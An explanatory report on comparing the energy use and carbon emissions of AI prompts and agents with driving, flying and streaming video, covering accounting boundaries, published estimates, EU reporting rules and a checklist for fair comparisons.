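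Timing probably explains much of the rest. Company accounts record the emissions from making a server in the year the company buys it, and Google is buying servers much faster than it is retiring them. The per-prompt figure spreads those emissions over years of expected use. This is fair to someone sending a prompt today as long as that use happens. If demand for AI falls short and companies retire the machines early, the hardware emissions assigned to each prompt will have been too low.

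## Count the same stages for the car, the flight or the television

Google's carbon footprint for a Gemini prompt includes a share of the emissions from making the servers. The usual figure for driving a mile in a petrol car, about 400 g of CO2, covers only exhaust emissions and leaves out those from refining the oil, making the car and building the road. People who compare AI with driving often examine the AI figure closely but accept the car figure without question.

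Cars, planes, televisions and data centres all take energy to make, to supply with fuel or electricity, and to run. A fair comparison counts each of these stages on both sides or on neither.

### A five-mile grocery trip

Suppose someone drives five miles to a shop and back in an average American petrol car. The EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*, updated in June 2026, gives 22.2 miles per gallon and 8.887 kg of CO2 per gallon:

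5 miles ÷ 22.2 miles per gallon = 0.225 gallons

0.225 gallons × 8.887 kg = 2.0 kg of CO2

A smaller car emits less. Masley's *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* uses 320 g a mile for a sedan, or 1.6 kg for five miles. A short trip probably emits more per mile than the car's average, because a cold engine burns more fuel.

The next stage is supplying the petrol. The EPA's *Comparison*, an online tool that compares a petrol car with an electric one, multiplies tailpipe emissions by 1.25 to cover drilling, refining and transport. That brings the trip's emissions to 2.5 kg.

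The EPA gives no figure for the emissions from making a car, so the table uses assumed values of 8 tonnes for the petrol car and 12 for the electric one, whose battery takes a lot of energy to make. If a car lasts 150,000 miles, each tonne adds 33 g to a five-mile trip. The electric car uses 0.30 kWh a mile, or 1.5 kWh for the trip, on a grid that emits 341 g per kWh. The per-mile and grid figures come from Hausfather's article in The Climate Brink.

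| Stage | Petrol car | Electric car |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.0 kg | 0.5 kg |
| Drilling, refining and transporting the petrol | 0.5 kg | None |
| Making the car (assumed) | 0.3 kg | 0.4 kg |
| Total | 2.8 kg | 0.9 kg |

Counting all the stages narrows the gap between the two cars from fourfold to threefold. The electric figure could be somewhat higher, because the EPA's tool assumes 0.37 kWh a mile, the median for 2024 models. At that rate, driving the five miles emits 0.6 kg.

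The electric car has no entry for fuel supply because grid averages count what power plants emit when they burn gas and coal, but leave out emissions from gas wells and coal mines. The EPA's tool therefore includes emissions from oil wells for petrol but not from gas wells for electricity. The usual figures for data centres rest on the same grid averages, so comparing AI with the 2.5 kg figure makes the petrol car look worse than it should. Tailpipe emissions match power-plant emissions best, so 2.0 kg is the safest figure to compare with a prompt's electricity.

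### Passengers and errands

Two people who share the car can each reasonably count half the trip's footprint, or 1.0 kg, but the second passenger changes the fuel use very little. Sharing saves a whole trip when that person would otherwise have driven separately.

If the shop is on the way home from work and adds only a one-mile detour, the shopping adds 0.4 kg of CO2 at the tailpipe, compared with 2.0 kg for a separate five-mile trip. Visiting the shop and the pharmacy in one six-mile loop emits 2.4 kg, or 1.2 kg per errand, which is 1.6 kg less than two five-mile trips. *Reduce Climate Change*, a page on the US government's fuel economy site, lists combining trips among the ways to cut a car's CO2.

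The decision also determines whether the car's manufacture belongs in the total. Couch would still own his car if he cycled to the shop, so skipping the drive saves the petrol, the emissions from supplying it and perhaps a little wear. Someone choosing between owning a car and living without one should count its manufacture too.

### A seat on a plane

Hundreds of passengers share a plane's fuel, often with several tonnes of cargo, so the figure for a flight depends on how the fuel is divided among them. A Boeing 787-9 burns 54,000 litres on a transatlantic crossing, which emits 135 tonnes of CO2 at roughly 2.5 kg per litre. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has a calculator that gives 322 kg for one passenger flying one way from New York to Paris, about 400 times less. A return trip doubles either figure.

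Cabin class matters too, because a business-class seat takes up more room and so gets a larger share of the fuel. ifeu (2026), a German environmental research institute, gives 195 g per passenger-kilometre for an economy seat on flights of 500 to 1,500 km, and 254 g for business class. On flights of 4,000 km or more, it gives 186 g for economy and an average of 207 g for all seats.

Planes also warm the climate in ways that CO2 figures don't include. They leave contrails, which are thin ice clouds that trap heat, and they emit nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere. Hausfather puts the extra warming at 50% or more of the CO2 effect. No single multiplier is correct, partly because contrails last for hours while much of the CO2 lasts for centuries. Contrails therefore look much worse when warming is counted over 20 years than over 100.

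The distance between New York and Paris is about 5,830 km, so several published figures can be applied to the same seat:

| What the figure counts | New York to Paris, one way |
|---|---|
| ICAO: CO2 from burning fuel | 322 kg |
| The same, with 50% added for contrails and other effects | 483 kg |
| UK government factor for long-haul flights, with contrails | 890 kg |
| ifeu factor for long-haul economy | 1,080 kg |

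Climatiq's *International long-haul flight* (2026) reproduces the UK factor for long-haul flights, 0.153 kg per passenger-kilometre. The factor includes an 8% allowance for planes not flying the shortest route, but not the emissions from supplying the fuel. *2026 Government Greenhouse Gas Conversion Factors For Company Reporting* (Bramwell, Ingledew and colleagues, 2026) treats freight, seat class, fuel supply and non-CO2 effects as separate adjustments, so users can choose which to include.

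The threefold range is normal for flights. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Harmonised guide on quantifying GHG emissions from flights* (2026) attributes it to the lack of a single standard, and notes that airlines rarely publish data for individual flights. The fuel-only figure is the one comparable to the electricity used by an AI prompt. The figure with contrails better estimates how much the flight warms the climate, and including them doesn't bias the comparison because data centres have no equivalent effect.

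### Ten ChatGPT questions a day and a flight to Paris

In February 2025, a LinkedIn post claimed that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much CO2 as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* traces the claim to an article from November 2024 in Vert, a French news outlet. Vert had used the online calculator EcoLogits, which put a short conversation with GPT-4 at about 270 g of CO2:

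10 conversations × 365 days × 272 g = about 992 kg

Science Feedback repeated the calculation and got the same result, then tried five flight calculators, whose estimates ranged from 322 kg (ICAO) to 1,000 kg. Its main objection was that the AI and flight estimates covered different stages. EcoLogits includes raw materials, transport, use and disposal of the hardware, while ICAO's figure includes only burning fuel. The choice of task also mattered, because ten tweet-length requests a day came to only 124 kg.

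Science Feedback is right that the stages don't match, but fixing this wouldn't refute the claim. Adding contrails and the missing stages to the flight would bring it closer to the 992 kg. The real problem is the AI figure. EcoLogits estimated 55 Wh for a single tweet, over 160 times Altman's 0.34 Wh for an average query. With Altman's figure, a year of ten questions a day looks very different:

3,650 questions × 0.34 Wh = 1.24 kWh

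1.24 kWh × 341 g per kWh = 0.42 kg

Doubling this for training and adding about a tenth for hardware gives roughly 1 kg. Even on ICAO's narrow figure, the flight to Paris emits over 300 times as much per seat.

Chatbots used more energy in 2024, when Vert made its estimate. Google's reported improvement implies about 8 Wh for a median Gemini prompt in May of that year. Ten such prompts a day would emit about 10 kg a year, or 22 kg with training and hardware, which is still only 7% of the ICAO figure.

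Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist consulted by Science Feedback, considered EcoLogits' method sound and its result consistent with scientific publications at the time. She also warned that multiplying the estimate for one request by thousands can give a total that is too high or too low, because a busy service needs bigger servers but runs them more efficiently. Later company data suggest that efficiency was the larger effect. In 2025, Elsworth and colleagues reported an EcoLogits range of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for a 50-token answer, far below the earlier 55 Wh, though the figures may be for different models.

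### Nine seconds of television

Google's best-known comparison has the opposite bias. Elsworth and colleagues set the median Gemini prompt beside a television that draws 100 W:

0.24 Wh ÷ 100 W = 0.0024 hours = 8.6 seconds

Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* repeated this comparison to the public, equating a prompt with "less than nine seconds" of television. The arithmetic is correct, but the prompt figure counts the data centre and leaves out the user's device, while the television figure counts only the user's device and leaves out the data centres and networks that deliver the programme.

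TechRadar's *Is the outrage over AI energy use overblown?* found that a television uses 99.97% of the electricity for streaming video at home, and the data centre uses 0.03%. If the screen draws 100 W, the data centre draws about 0.03 W, and one prompt uses as much data-centre electricity as eight hours of streaming.

The IEA's data give a much shorter time. *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (IEA, 2020) estimated that an hour of Netflix in 2019 used 77 Wh, with 72% used by devices, 23% by networks and 5% by data centres. The data centres therefore used about 4 Wh an hour, so one prompt uses as much electricity as they use for nearly four minutes of streaming. The IEA's data-centre share is probably too high, because it comes from Netflix's total electricity use, which includes offices and studios. The true figure for data centres alone is probably between four minutes and eight hours,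 far more than nine seconds.

The other consistent method is to count the whole chain for both chatting and streaming. A 30 W laptop uses 0.5 Wh per minute of chatting. Estimates of the network's energy use depend on the method. Masley assumes 10 Wh per gigabyte, so a 10-kilobyte answer uses about 0.0001 Wh. (He gives a maximum of 0.00001 Wh, a tenth of what his own inputs imply, but either figure is negligible.) The IEA divides network energy by viewing time, because routers and exchanges draw power even when little data flows. This gives about 0.3 Wh of network energy per minute online. A minute of chatting with one prompt uses 0.74 to 1.04 Wh, depending on the network estimate, against 1.28 Wh for a minute of streaming.

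| What both sides count | One prompt equals |
|---|---|
| Google's version: data centre for AI, screen for television | 9 seconds of television |
| Data centres only, IEA | Nearly 4 minutes of streaming |
| Data centres only, TechRadar | About 8 hours of streaming |
| Devices, networks and data centres | 35 to 49 seconds of streaming |

For deciding how to spend an evening, the last row is the relevant one. It shows that chatting and streaming use similar amounts of electricity per minute, mostly in the home. The middle rows are more useful for planning data centres, because text AI puts far more load on data centres than video does, and cloud gaming puts on even more. TechRadar calculates that one prompt uses the same data-centre electricity as 3.3 seconds of cloud gaming.

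The mismatched stages are a better reason to distrust Google's television comparison than the objection raised by The Decoder, which called it classic PR because nobody watches television for nine seconds and almost nobody sends only one prompt. Multiplying both sides answers that objection, since 20 prompts use about as much energy as three minutes of television.

Willison's Netflix comparison avoids part of the mismatch because his streaming figure includes networks and data centres. He divided Altman's 0.34 Wh by 240 Wh per hour of streaming and got 5.1 seconds. But the 240 Wh was the top of an IEA range from early 2020, and the IEA cut its estimate to 77 Wh that December, which raises the result to 16 seconds.

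### Half an hour of Netflix and a four-mile drive

A misleading comparison about streaming video came before those about chatbots. In October 2019 the news agency AFP reported that half an hour of online video emits 1.6 kg of CO2, as much as driving 3.9 miles. The New York Post, Yahoo and others turned it into a claim about Netflix. The number came from an interview with a member of The Shift Project, a French think tank, though Transformer attributes it to a study.

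Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) explain in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?* that when a journalist asked about 30 minutes of video, their colleague worked out an answer on the spot from a spreadsheet designed for worldwide averages. The spreadsheet treated 3 megabits per second as 3 megabytes per second, which made the result eight times too high because a byte is eight bits. The corrected figure is 0.2 kg per half hour.

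The IEA puts it at 18 g, or 90 times less than the original claim. Most of the remaining elevenfold gap comes from The Shift Project's assumptions, which the IEA considers about 50 times too high for networks and 35 times too high for data centres. The Shift Project also underestimated the devices' energy use about fourfold, because it assumed that people watch only on phones and laptops, when 70% of Netflix viewing was on televisions.

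The comparison also counted different stages on each side. The video figure included devices, networks and data centres, while 1.6 kg over 3.9 miles is about 410 g a mile, which covers only tailpipe emissions. Including the emissions from supplying petrol would cut the drive to a little over three miles. That error is tiny beside the factor of 90, so the claim would still have been wrong if the stages had matched. The IEA equates its 18 g with driving about 100 metres, though an average American car emits that much in about 70 metres.

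Efoui Hess and Geist accept the eightfold error but defend the rest of their approach. They point out that the IEA analyst's own scenarios ranged from 0.037 to 1.199 kWh an hour, a factor of 32, depending on the device, connection and picture quality. They also note that their corrected 0.4 kg an hour is close to a peer-reviewed estimate for the United States. That estimate describes streaming in 2011, though, and the IEA says that data centres and networks have roughly doubled in efficiency every couple of years. Within the year, the IEA cut its own estimate from 82 to 36 g an hour, which supports their point about uncertainty but moved the IEA's figure further from theirs. Koomey (2020), in *Go ahead and watch a movie on Netflix!*, separately estimated less than 20 g per half hour.

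The IEA made its own boundary mistake when it checked the claim. It multiplied The Shift Project's corrected figure by all of Netflix's viewing, got 94 TWh a year, and noted that this was 200 times the 0.45 TWh that Netflix reported. But Netflix's figure leaves out its viewers' televisions and home routers. At the IEA's own figure of 77 Wh an hour, the same viewing takes about 9.4 TWh, or 21 times what Netflix reported. The Shift Project's corrected figure was therefore about ten times too high, not 200 times.

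The correction spread more slowly than the claim, which was still appearing on Facebook in July 2022. Hugo then debunked it for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *No, watching 30 minutes of Netflix does not release the same amount*.

### Do critics add hidden costs only to AI?

A blog post objected to comparing a prompt with nine seconds of television, on the grounds that a prompt uses little energy only because of a vast and growing build-out of data centres. Masley replied that television has a large infrastructure too, and that people give a car's emissions per mile without mentioning the factory or the roads. He suspects that infrastructure roughly cancels out if it is added to both sides.

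We can test this with the figures above. Masley starts with 0.3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt, raises it to 0.5 Wh to include training, and adds 4% for making the chips. Training and chipmaking together multiply the prompt's footprint by about 1.7. If training takes as much energy as answering prompts, and hardware adds 12%, the multiplier is about 2.2.

For a 100 W television, the IEA's estimates of networks and data centres add about 22 W. The IEA also says that production accounts for about a third of a television's lifecycle emissions, so making the set adds about half as much as running it. The total is about 1.7 times the screen's electricity. Nine seconds of television becomes 9 to 12 seconds once both sides include these stages, so Masley is right about television. The television total would be higher still if it included making the programmes, the closest equivalent to training.

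The car's hidden stages add less than the prompt's. Supplying the petrol adds 25%, and making the car adds about 13% on the assumption above. Masley puts the emissions from maintaining American roads at 69 million tonnes a year, which is 21 g for each of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive, or another 5%. Together these make the car's multiplier about 1.4, so counting everything shifts the comparison against AI by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. An electric car's multiplier is about 2, much like the prompt's. These shifts don't matter when one side is hundreds of times larger, but they could reverse a close result, such as a comparison between a heavy agent user's year and an electric car's.

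Masley's complaint that accusations of omission are often "one-directional" is harder to sustain. Sorting some well-known comparisons by what each side counts gives a mixed picture:

| Claim | AI or digital side | Everyday side | Side that counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten GPT-4 uses a day and a flight, with ICAO's figure | Whole life cycle | Burning fuel | AI |
| Half an hour of Netflix and a drive | Devices, networks, data centres | Tailpipe | Video |
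| A prompt and nine seconds of television | Data centre | Screen | Neither, they count different stages |
| GPT-3 and 112 cars driven for a year | Power-plant emissions | Tailpipe | Neither, they match |
| Training and five cars' lifetimes | Power-plant emissions | Fuel and making the car | Cars |

The first two examples support Masley, but the last and most famous one does not. A version of it in his own collection explicitly includes manufacturing in the car's total, while the AI total includes neither chips nor buildings. Matching the stages would have made training look worse.

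He also warns against counting consequences too far removed from the prompt. If a prompt is responsible for encouraging more data centres, he argues, it should also get credit for the emissions that AI might prevent. He cites an IEA projection of 4 g avoided for every gram that data centres emit, which would give each prompt a negative footprint. He calls this reasoning "goofy" and prefers to leave such forecasts out. That is sensible for a single prompt, because forecast savings depend on what other people do with AI, and the footprint of a car trip likewise leaves out any benefit to the shop the driver visits.

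## Assemble and report a fair accounting boundary

The table lists the stages in the full boundary for an AI request, with the matching stages for a petrol car. A fair comparison includes each row for both activities or for neither.

| Stage | What to include | How to allocate it | Who holds the data | Matching stage for a petrol car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and final training | Experiments, failed runs and the final run | In proportion to the computing each request uses, as a separate figure | The developer | Designing and testing the car |
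| Inference | AI chips, the rest of the server, idle reserve machines, cooling and power conversion | By the machine time each request uses | The company running the servers (some customers can see their own token counts) | Burning the petrol |
| Hardware manufacture | Chips, servers and the data-centre building | Over the working life, then by machine time | Chip and server makers, data-centre owners | Making the car |
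| Networks and devices | The internet connection, and the phone or laptop | By time online, with the device only if the user switched it on for the task | Network operators and the user | Maintaining the roads |
| Electricity supply | Power-plant emissions, line losses, and extracting and transporting the fuel | By kWh, at the average for the local grid | Governments publish grid averages, and the data-centre operator knows the site and its contracts | Drilling, refining and transporting the petrol |

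The rows differ widely in size. Llopis-Garcia estimated several of them for a mid-sized model on the world's average grid. Making the servers accounts for 2.8% of the emissions from answering requests, and constructing the data centre for 1.3%. He cites estimates of at most 0.43% for the internet connection and about 0.11% for stored data. He leaves out anything under 1%, which is a sensible cutoff.

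The user's device is the exception, because a laptop can use more electricity during a short exchange than the data centre does. Llopis-Garcia leaves devices out because his method is for companies, which already count their laptops' electricity elsewhere. Someone comparing an evening of chatting with a drive has no such accounts, so the rule in the table applies.

The electricity row can introduce an easily overlooked mismatch with the driving figures. Llopis-Garcia's grid figures include emissions from supplying the fuel, but the US average of 341 g per kWh does not. Llopis-Garcia's figures are therefore comparable to the 2.5 kg for a five-mile drive, which includes drilling and refining, rather than the 2.0 kg from the exhaust alone.

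### Three published methods

The most general rules are in *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), which the European standards body ETSI wrote with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The ITU published the same technical content as Recommendation L.1801. ETSI sent its own version, ES 204 135, to its members for a vote in April 2026.

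The rules adapt life cycle assessment to AI. The production stage covers making the hardware, designing the system and initially training it, while the use stage covers inference and any later retraining. Assessors must also report training separately and split it into initial training and retraining, because developers can measure initial training but usually have to estimate retraining.

Under ETSI's approach, what belongs inside the boundary depends on the functional unit. Its example is a smart fridge with a basic mode and an enhanced mode that uses AI to adjust the cooling. If the unit is ten years of cooling in basic mode, the assessment excludes the AI, but if it is ten years in enhanced mode, the assessment must include it. For text, the suggested unit is a number of prompt, "thinking" and generated tokens. This leaves out quality, which ETSI concedes is hard to define for text because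 it could mean readable, interesting or free of invented facts.

ETSI's rules also require the two things compared to provide the same function, such as a video call with and without AI features, or a web search with and without generative AI. A chatbot answer and a car trip serve different functions, so comparing their energy use can give a reader a sense of scale but can't show that one is more efficient than the other.

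For companies that buy AI services, Bistline and colleagues at Watershed propose a narrower method in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. It has three tiers, and a company uses the best one for which it has data. They apply the tiers to an invented financial firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model:

| Tier | How it works | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Spend | Dollars × average emissions of the data-processing industry | 13.4 t |
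| Activity, simple | Total tokens × one energy figure × the US average grid | 9.1 t |
| Activity, detailed | Input and output tokens separately × the regional grid | 5.4 t |
| Provider | The AI company's own figures, here borrowed from Google | 4.5 t |

Much of the drop between the two activity rows comes from a different energy assumption. The simple version uses 0.80 kWh per million tokens, and the detailed one works out at 0.48. The steady fall therefore doesn't show that better data generally reveal lower emissions. Bistline and colleagues warn that the order could reverse for a firm whose supplier uses a dirtier grid.

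Llopis-Garcia uses four tiers because he splits token data into exact counts and estimates. The extra tier is for office products that show an employer how many staff have accounts but not how many tokens they use, so he assumes 30 messages a month per active user. His top tier is for an AI company's carbon report on a customer's own use. It is empty because no major provider offers one that an independent body has checked.

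His method gives 8.5 kg a year for a firm of 200 people. Fifty developers using coding agents come to 2.1 tonnes on a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes on a leading one, or 42 and 166 kg per developer. Hausfather estimated 370 kg for his own year of heavy use.

The two company methods can be compared on the same million tokens. At the default mix implied by Llopis-Garcia's formula, about 85% are input. Bistline and colleagues' default factors then give:

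(850 × 0.32 Wh) + (150 × 0.96 Wh) = 416 Wh

416 Wh × 1.1 PUE × 341 g per kWh = 156 g

156 g + 17 g for hardware + 100 g for training = 273 g

Llopis-Garcia's figure for a mid-sized model is 39 g, seven times lower. He assumes the world's average grid, which is dirtier than the American one, so the gap in energy is even wider. His energy figures come from benchmarks of open models, while Bistline and colleagues scaled theirs from Google's median prompt and had to guess its length. Model size explains part of the difference, since his developer example implies that a leading model emits about four times as much. But his mid-sized figure is probably too low for a typical commercial service, because he reports that published estimates for mid-sized models are 2.4 to 7.2 times his own, and he hasn't tested his method against metered electricity.

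### Where the methods disagree

Bistline and colleagues' 100 g for training alone is more than twice Llopis-Garcia's total. Training is also where the three methods differ most in principle.

| | ETSI and ITU | Bistline and colleagues | Llopis-Garcia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | In the total, and also shown separately | Separate line | In the total |
| Experiments and failed runs | Research and design in the total | Unsettled, and missing from the default figure | Separate line |
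| Internet connection | Counted | Not listed | Left out as too small |
| User's device | Optional | Left out | Left out |
| Electricity | Clean-power purchases preferred | Both accounting methods | Average for the local grid |

Llopis-Garcia includes the final training run in his main figure of 39 g because the run belongs to one released model and some developers disclose it. He argues that the rest of a company's research doesn't belong to any single model, so he reports all development separately. Counting all development instead of only the final run multiplies the 39 g by 1.5 to 2.9.

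Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training separately because the number of uses is so uncertain. In their example, they divide a training footprint of 10,000 tonnes, based on Meta's disclosure for a Llama model, by an assumed 100 trillion tokens over the model's life. Training is 5% of the hypothetical firm's footprint if the model handles ten times as many tokens, and 83% if it handles a tenth as many. They don't follow their own advice in the example, because the totals for the activity and provider tiers include 1.8 tonnes from training. Without training, the firm's footprint would be 3.6 tonnes instead of 5.4.

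Their figure of 100 trillion tokens also looks low for a model that people use for coding. Hausfather's agents processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks, so about 31,000 people working like him would reach 100 trillion in the same time. Most of those tokens would be cached, so whether the figure is too low depends on whether re-reading a token counts as a use. The 10,000 tonnes of emissions spread across the tokens is far below Epoch AI's estimate of 150,000 for Grok 4 and excludes experiments. These errors shift the emissions per token in opposite directions, and nobody outside the developers can say which is larger.

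The methods also treat shared models differently. ETSI's rules require assessors to divide the impact of a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt into others) among the derived models, based on their expected use and their number, but give no formula for combining the two. Suppose a base model took 1,000 MWh to train and three derived models will handle 60%, 30% and 10% of the tokens. The least-used model's share is 100 MWh if the energy is divided by use, but 333 MWh if it is divided equally. Dividing by use is fairer, because otherwise a developer could shrink the main product's share by releasing several variants that few people use.

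There is sharper disagreement over distillation, in which a large "teacher" model writes examples for training a smaller "student". Bistline and colleagues count the energy used to write the examples toward the student's footprint, but attribute the teacher's own training to the teacher. They compare this to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the recycling but not the original smelting. ETSI's rules instead assign a share of the earlier model's impact to the later one. The recycling approach rewards efficient small models, but if the developer never releases the teacher, the teacher's training won't appear in any product's figure.

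For comparisons with driving or flying, it is best to give separate energy figures for answering a request and for all development, since the final training run alone leaves out most of the development energy. ETSI's preference for counting clean-power purchases suits a company's own report better than these comparisons, which need the grid average for both activities.

### What EU law requires

Companies will have to produce some of the missing data under EU law, but little of it will reach the public. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the models' energy consumption, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a summary by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Annex XI, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls for the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A company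 that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing it used.

Llopis-Garcia points out that this documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to customers. He thinks the requirement mainly concerns training because it comes straight after one about training time and computing. But its text doesn't say "training", and he notes that the Act uses the word elsewhere when it means only training. The European Commission has consulted on how to measure energy use in both development and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The results could inform an energy and emissions label for AI.

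Separate rules cover companies that buy cloud services. EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on reporting standards, published the EU's revised climate reporting standard as *ESRS E1* (2026). It requires companies to disclose emissions from purchased cloud computing and data-centre services "if applicable", as part of their purchased goods and services. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) makes the revised standards compulsory for financial years starting in 2027 or later and optional for 2026. They apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

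The new line will combine AI with file storage, databases and everything else a company rents from a data centre. A reader could learn that a bank's cloud emissions doubled without learning whether AI was the reason. The rules do stop companies from making their reported emissions look lower by subtracting carbon credits.

Data-centre operators in the EU also have reporting duties, but the rules keep each site's report confidential, according to EUDCA, the European data-centre industry's association. The public gets totals for each country and for the EU, along with indicators such as PUE for each size and type of data centre. Researchers can use this data to improve the overhead figure in an estimate, but not to check a particular company's figure for energy per prompt.

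### The grocery trip against three kinds of AI request

A five-mile round trip to the shop in an average American petrol car emits 2.0 kg of CO2 from the exhaust. On the average US grid, the same emissions come from 5.87 kWh of electricity:

2,000 g ÷ 341 g per kWh = 5.87 kWh

Dividing by the energy of each request gives the number that equals the trip:

| Request | What the energy figure counts | Energy per request | Requests equal to the trip |
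|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | Servers, idle machines and building, without training | 0.24 Wh | About 24,000 |
| Chatbot message, as estimated by Epoch AI | Answering the message and a share of development | 0.6 Wh | About 10,000 |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | Data-centre electricity, without training | 150 Wh | About 40 |

These are different requests under different boundaries, so the table can't rank the products. It also mixes a median (Gemini) with a mean (Hausfather).

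Each number also has a wide range. With Hausfather's uncertainty range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, the trip equals 20 to 100 agent prompts. The grid matters about as much. The trip equals about 12,000 Gemini prompts or 20 agent prompts in the dirtiest grid region on the US mainland, and 67,000 or 107 in the cleanest, upstate New York. Combining both uncertainties gives 10 to 270 agent prompts, still far below the lowest figure for chat.

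Using the same boundary for all three requests explains part of the difference between them. If development takes as much energy as answering requests, including it raises a Gemini prompt to 0.48 Wh and an agent prompt to 300 Wh. The trip then uses as much energy as about 12,000 Gemini prompts, 10,000 of the messages Epoch AI estimated or 20 agent prompts. The two chat figures are then close, so most of the gap between them came from what each one included. The agent still uses at least 500 times as much energy per prompt as either chat figure.

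Counting the hardware and the car's other stages changes the result again, but not by much. The drive comes to about 2.8 kg with petrol supply and the making of the car. Development and hardware together multiply a prompt's emissions by about 2.2:

0.24 Wh × 2.2 × 0.341 g per Wh = 0.18 g

2,800 g ÷ 0.18 g = about 16,000 Gemini prompts, or 25 agent prompts

The number of prompts means little without the rate at which someone sends them. A person who sends 20 chat prompts a day would need more than three years to match the trip. Hausfather also typed about 20 prompts a day, but his agents matched the trip in two days.

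A published comparison could read, "Driving five miles in an average American petrol car emits as much CO2 as generating the electricity for about 24,000 median Gemini text prompts on the average US grid, excluding training." Readers can check every part of this sentence, though it is longer than a headline.

### What to report separately

Some claims about AI also count emissions that its use prevents or causes elsewhere, such as those from a drive that a chatbot made unnecessary. ETSI has a separate procedure for these effects, which requires an assessor to identify the user and the use, observe what that person did before adopting AI, and trace what changed, including changes that raise emissions.

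ETSI's example is a company whose programmers start using AI. They may search the web less and visit fewer forums, but they may also test their code differently and find security flaws later. Some go back to working without AI. The company may also start to sell things it couldn't make before, such as software for self-driving vehicles. Those products could easily affect emissions more than the AI does, depending on how customers use them.

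The grocery trip shows how sensitive a total is to such effects. A five-mile drive emits as much CO2 as the electricity for 24,000 prompts. A chatbot that prevents one such drive in every 24,000 prompts therefore offsets its electricity emissions, while one that causes an extra drive at the same rate, perhaps by recommending a restaurant, doubles the total. Either rate could plausibly be higher. Until someone has observed both, a report should list avoided trips separately, with their assumptions, and not subtract them from the AI figure.

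Cheaper computing can also lead people to use more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Bistline and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If use more than doubles in that time, total energy use still rises. A person who switches from chat to agents can use more energy than before, even after the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt that Google reported.

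Forecasts of AI's overall effect on emissions vary widely. Bistline and colleagues cite modelling, based on experts' judgements, in which AI's effect on CO2 emissions in 2040 ranges from an 11% increase to a 1.4% decrease. The IEA projection of avoided emissions that Masley cites is much more favourable. Any per-prompt figure that included either forecast would depend mostly on which forecast was chosen.

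Water needs its own figure because its effects are local and a litre matters more in a dry place. A useful report specifies whether the figure includes the water used by power plants as well as by the data centre's cooling, and separates withdrawal, where most of the water returns to the river, from consumption, where it evaporates. Bistline and colleagues explain that no regional water figure works as well as a grid's carbon intensity, because two plants that burn the same fuel can use very different amounts of water depending on their cooling systems.

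A carbon total also leaves out local air pollution, whether from busy roads or gas turbines. This is becoming more important for AI, since about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity would come with its own power generation, and gas would supply nearly three-quarters of that generation. A fair statement names the places affected by each activity being compared. The EU's reporting standards also separate these effects, covering greenhouse gases in the climate standard, nitrogen and sulphur oxides in the pollution standard, and water in another.

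### A checklist for a published comparison

1. Decide what the comparison is meant to help with: one person's choice, a company's product or the growth of the whole industry. Check that both figures fit it.
2. Find the original source of the AI figure, and note its date and the model it describes.
3. Check what the figure is per. For a prompt, find out whether it is a median or a mean and whether an agent did the work.
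4. Write down the stages counted on each side and cross out any that appear on only one.
5. See whether training is included and, if so, whether that means the final run or all development, and how many uses share it.
6. Find out whether someone measured the AI figure in a busy service, in a test with one request at a time, or not at all.
7. Check that any electricity on either side uses the same kind of carbon intensity, and that nobody has equated a kWh of fuel with a kWh of electricity.
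8. For a flight or a car, check whether the figure is for one passenger or the whole vehicle.
9. Take out any avoided emissions and see what is left.
10. Make the AI figure three times higher, then three times lower. If the conclusion changes, the comparison is too close to call.
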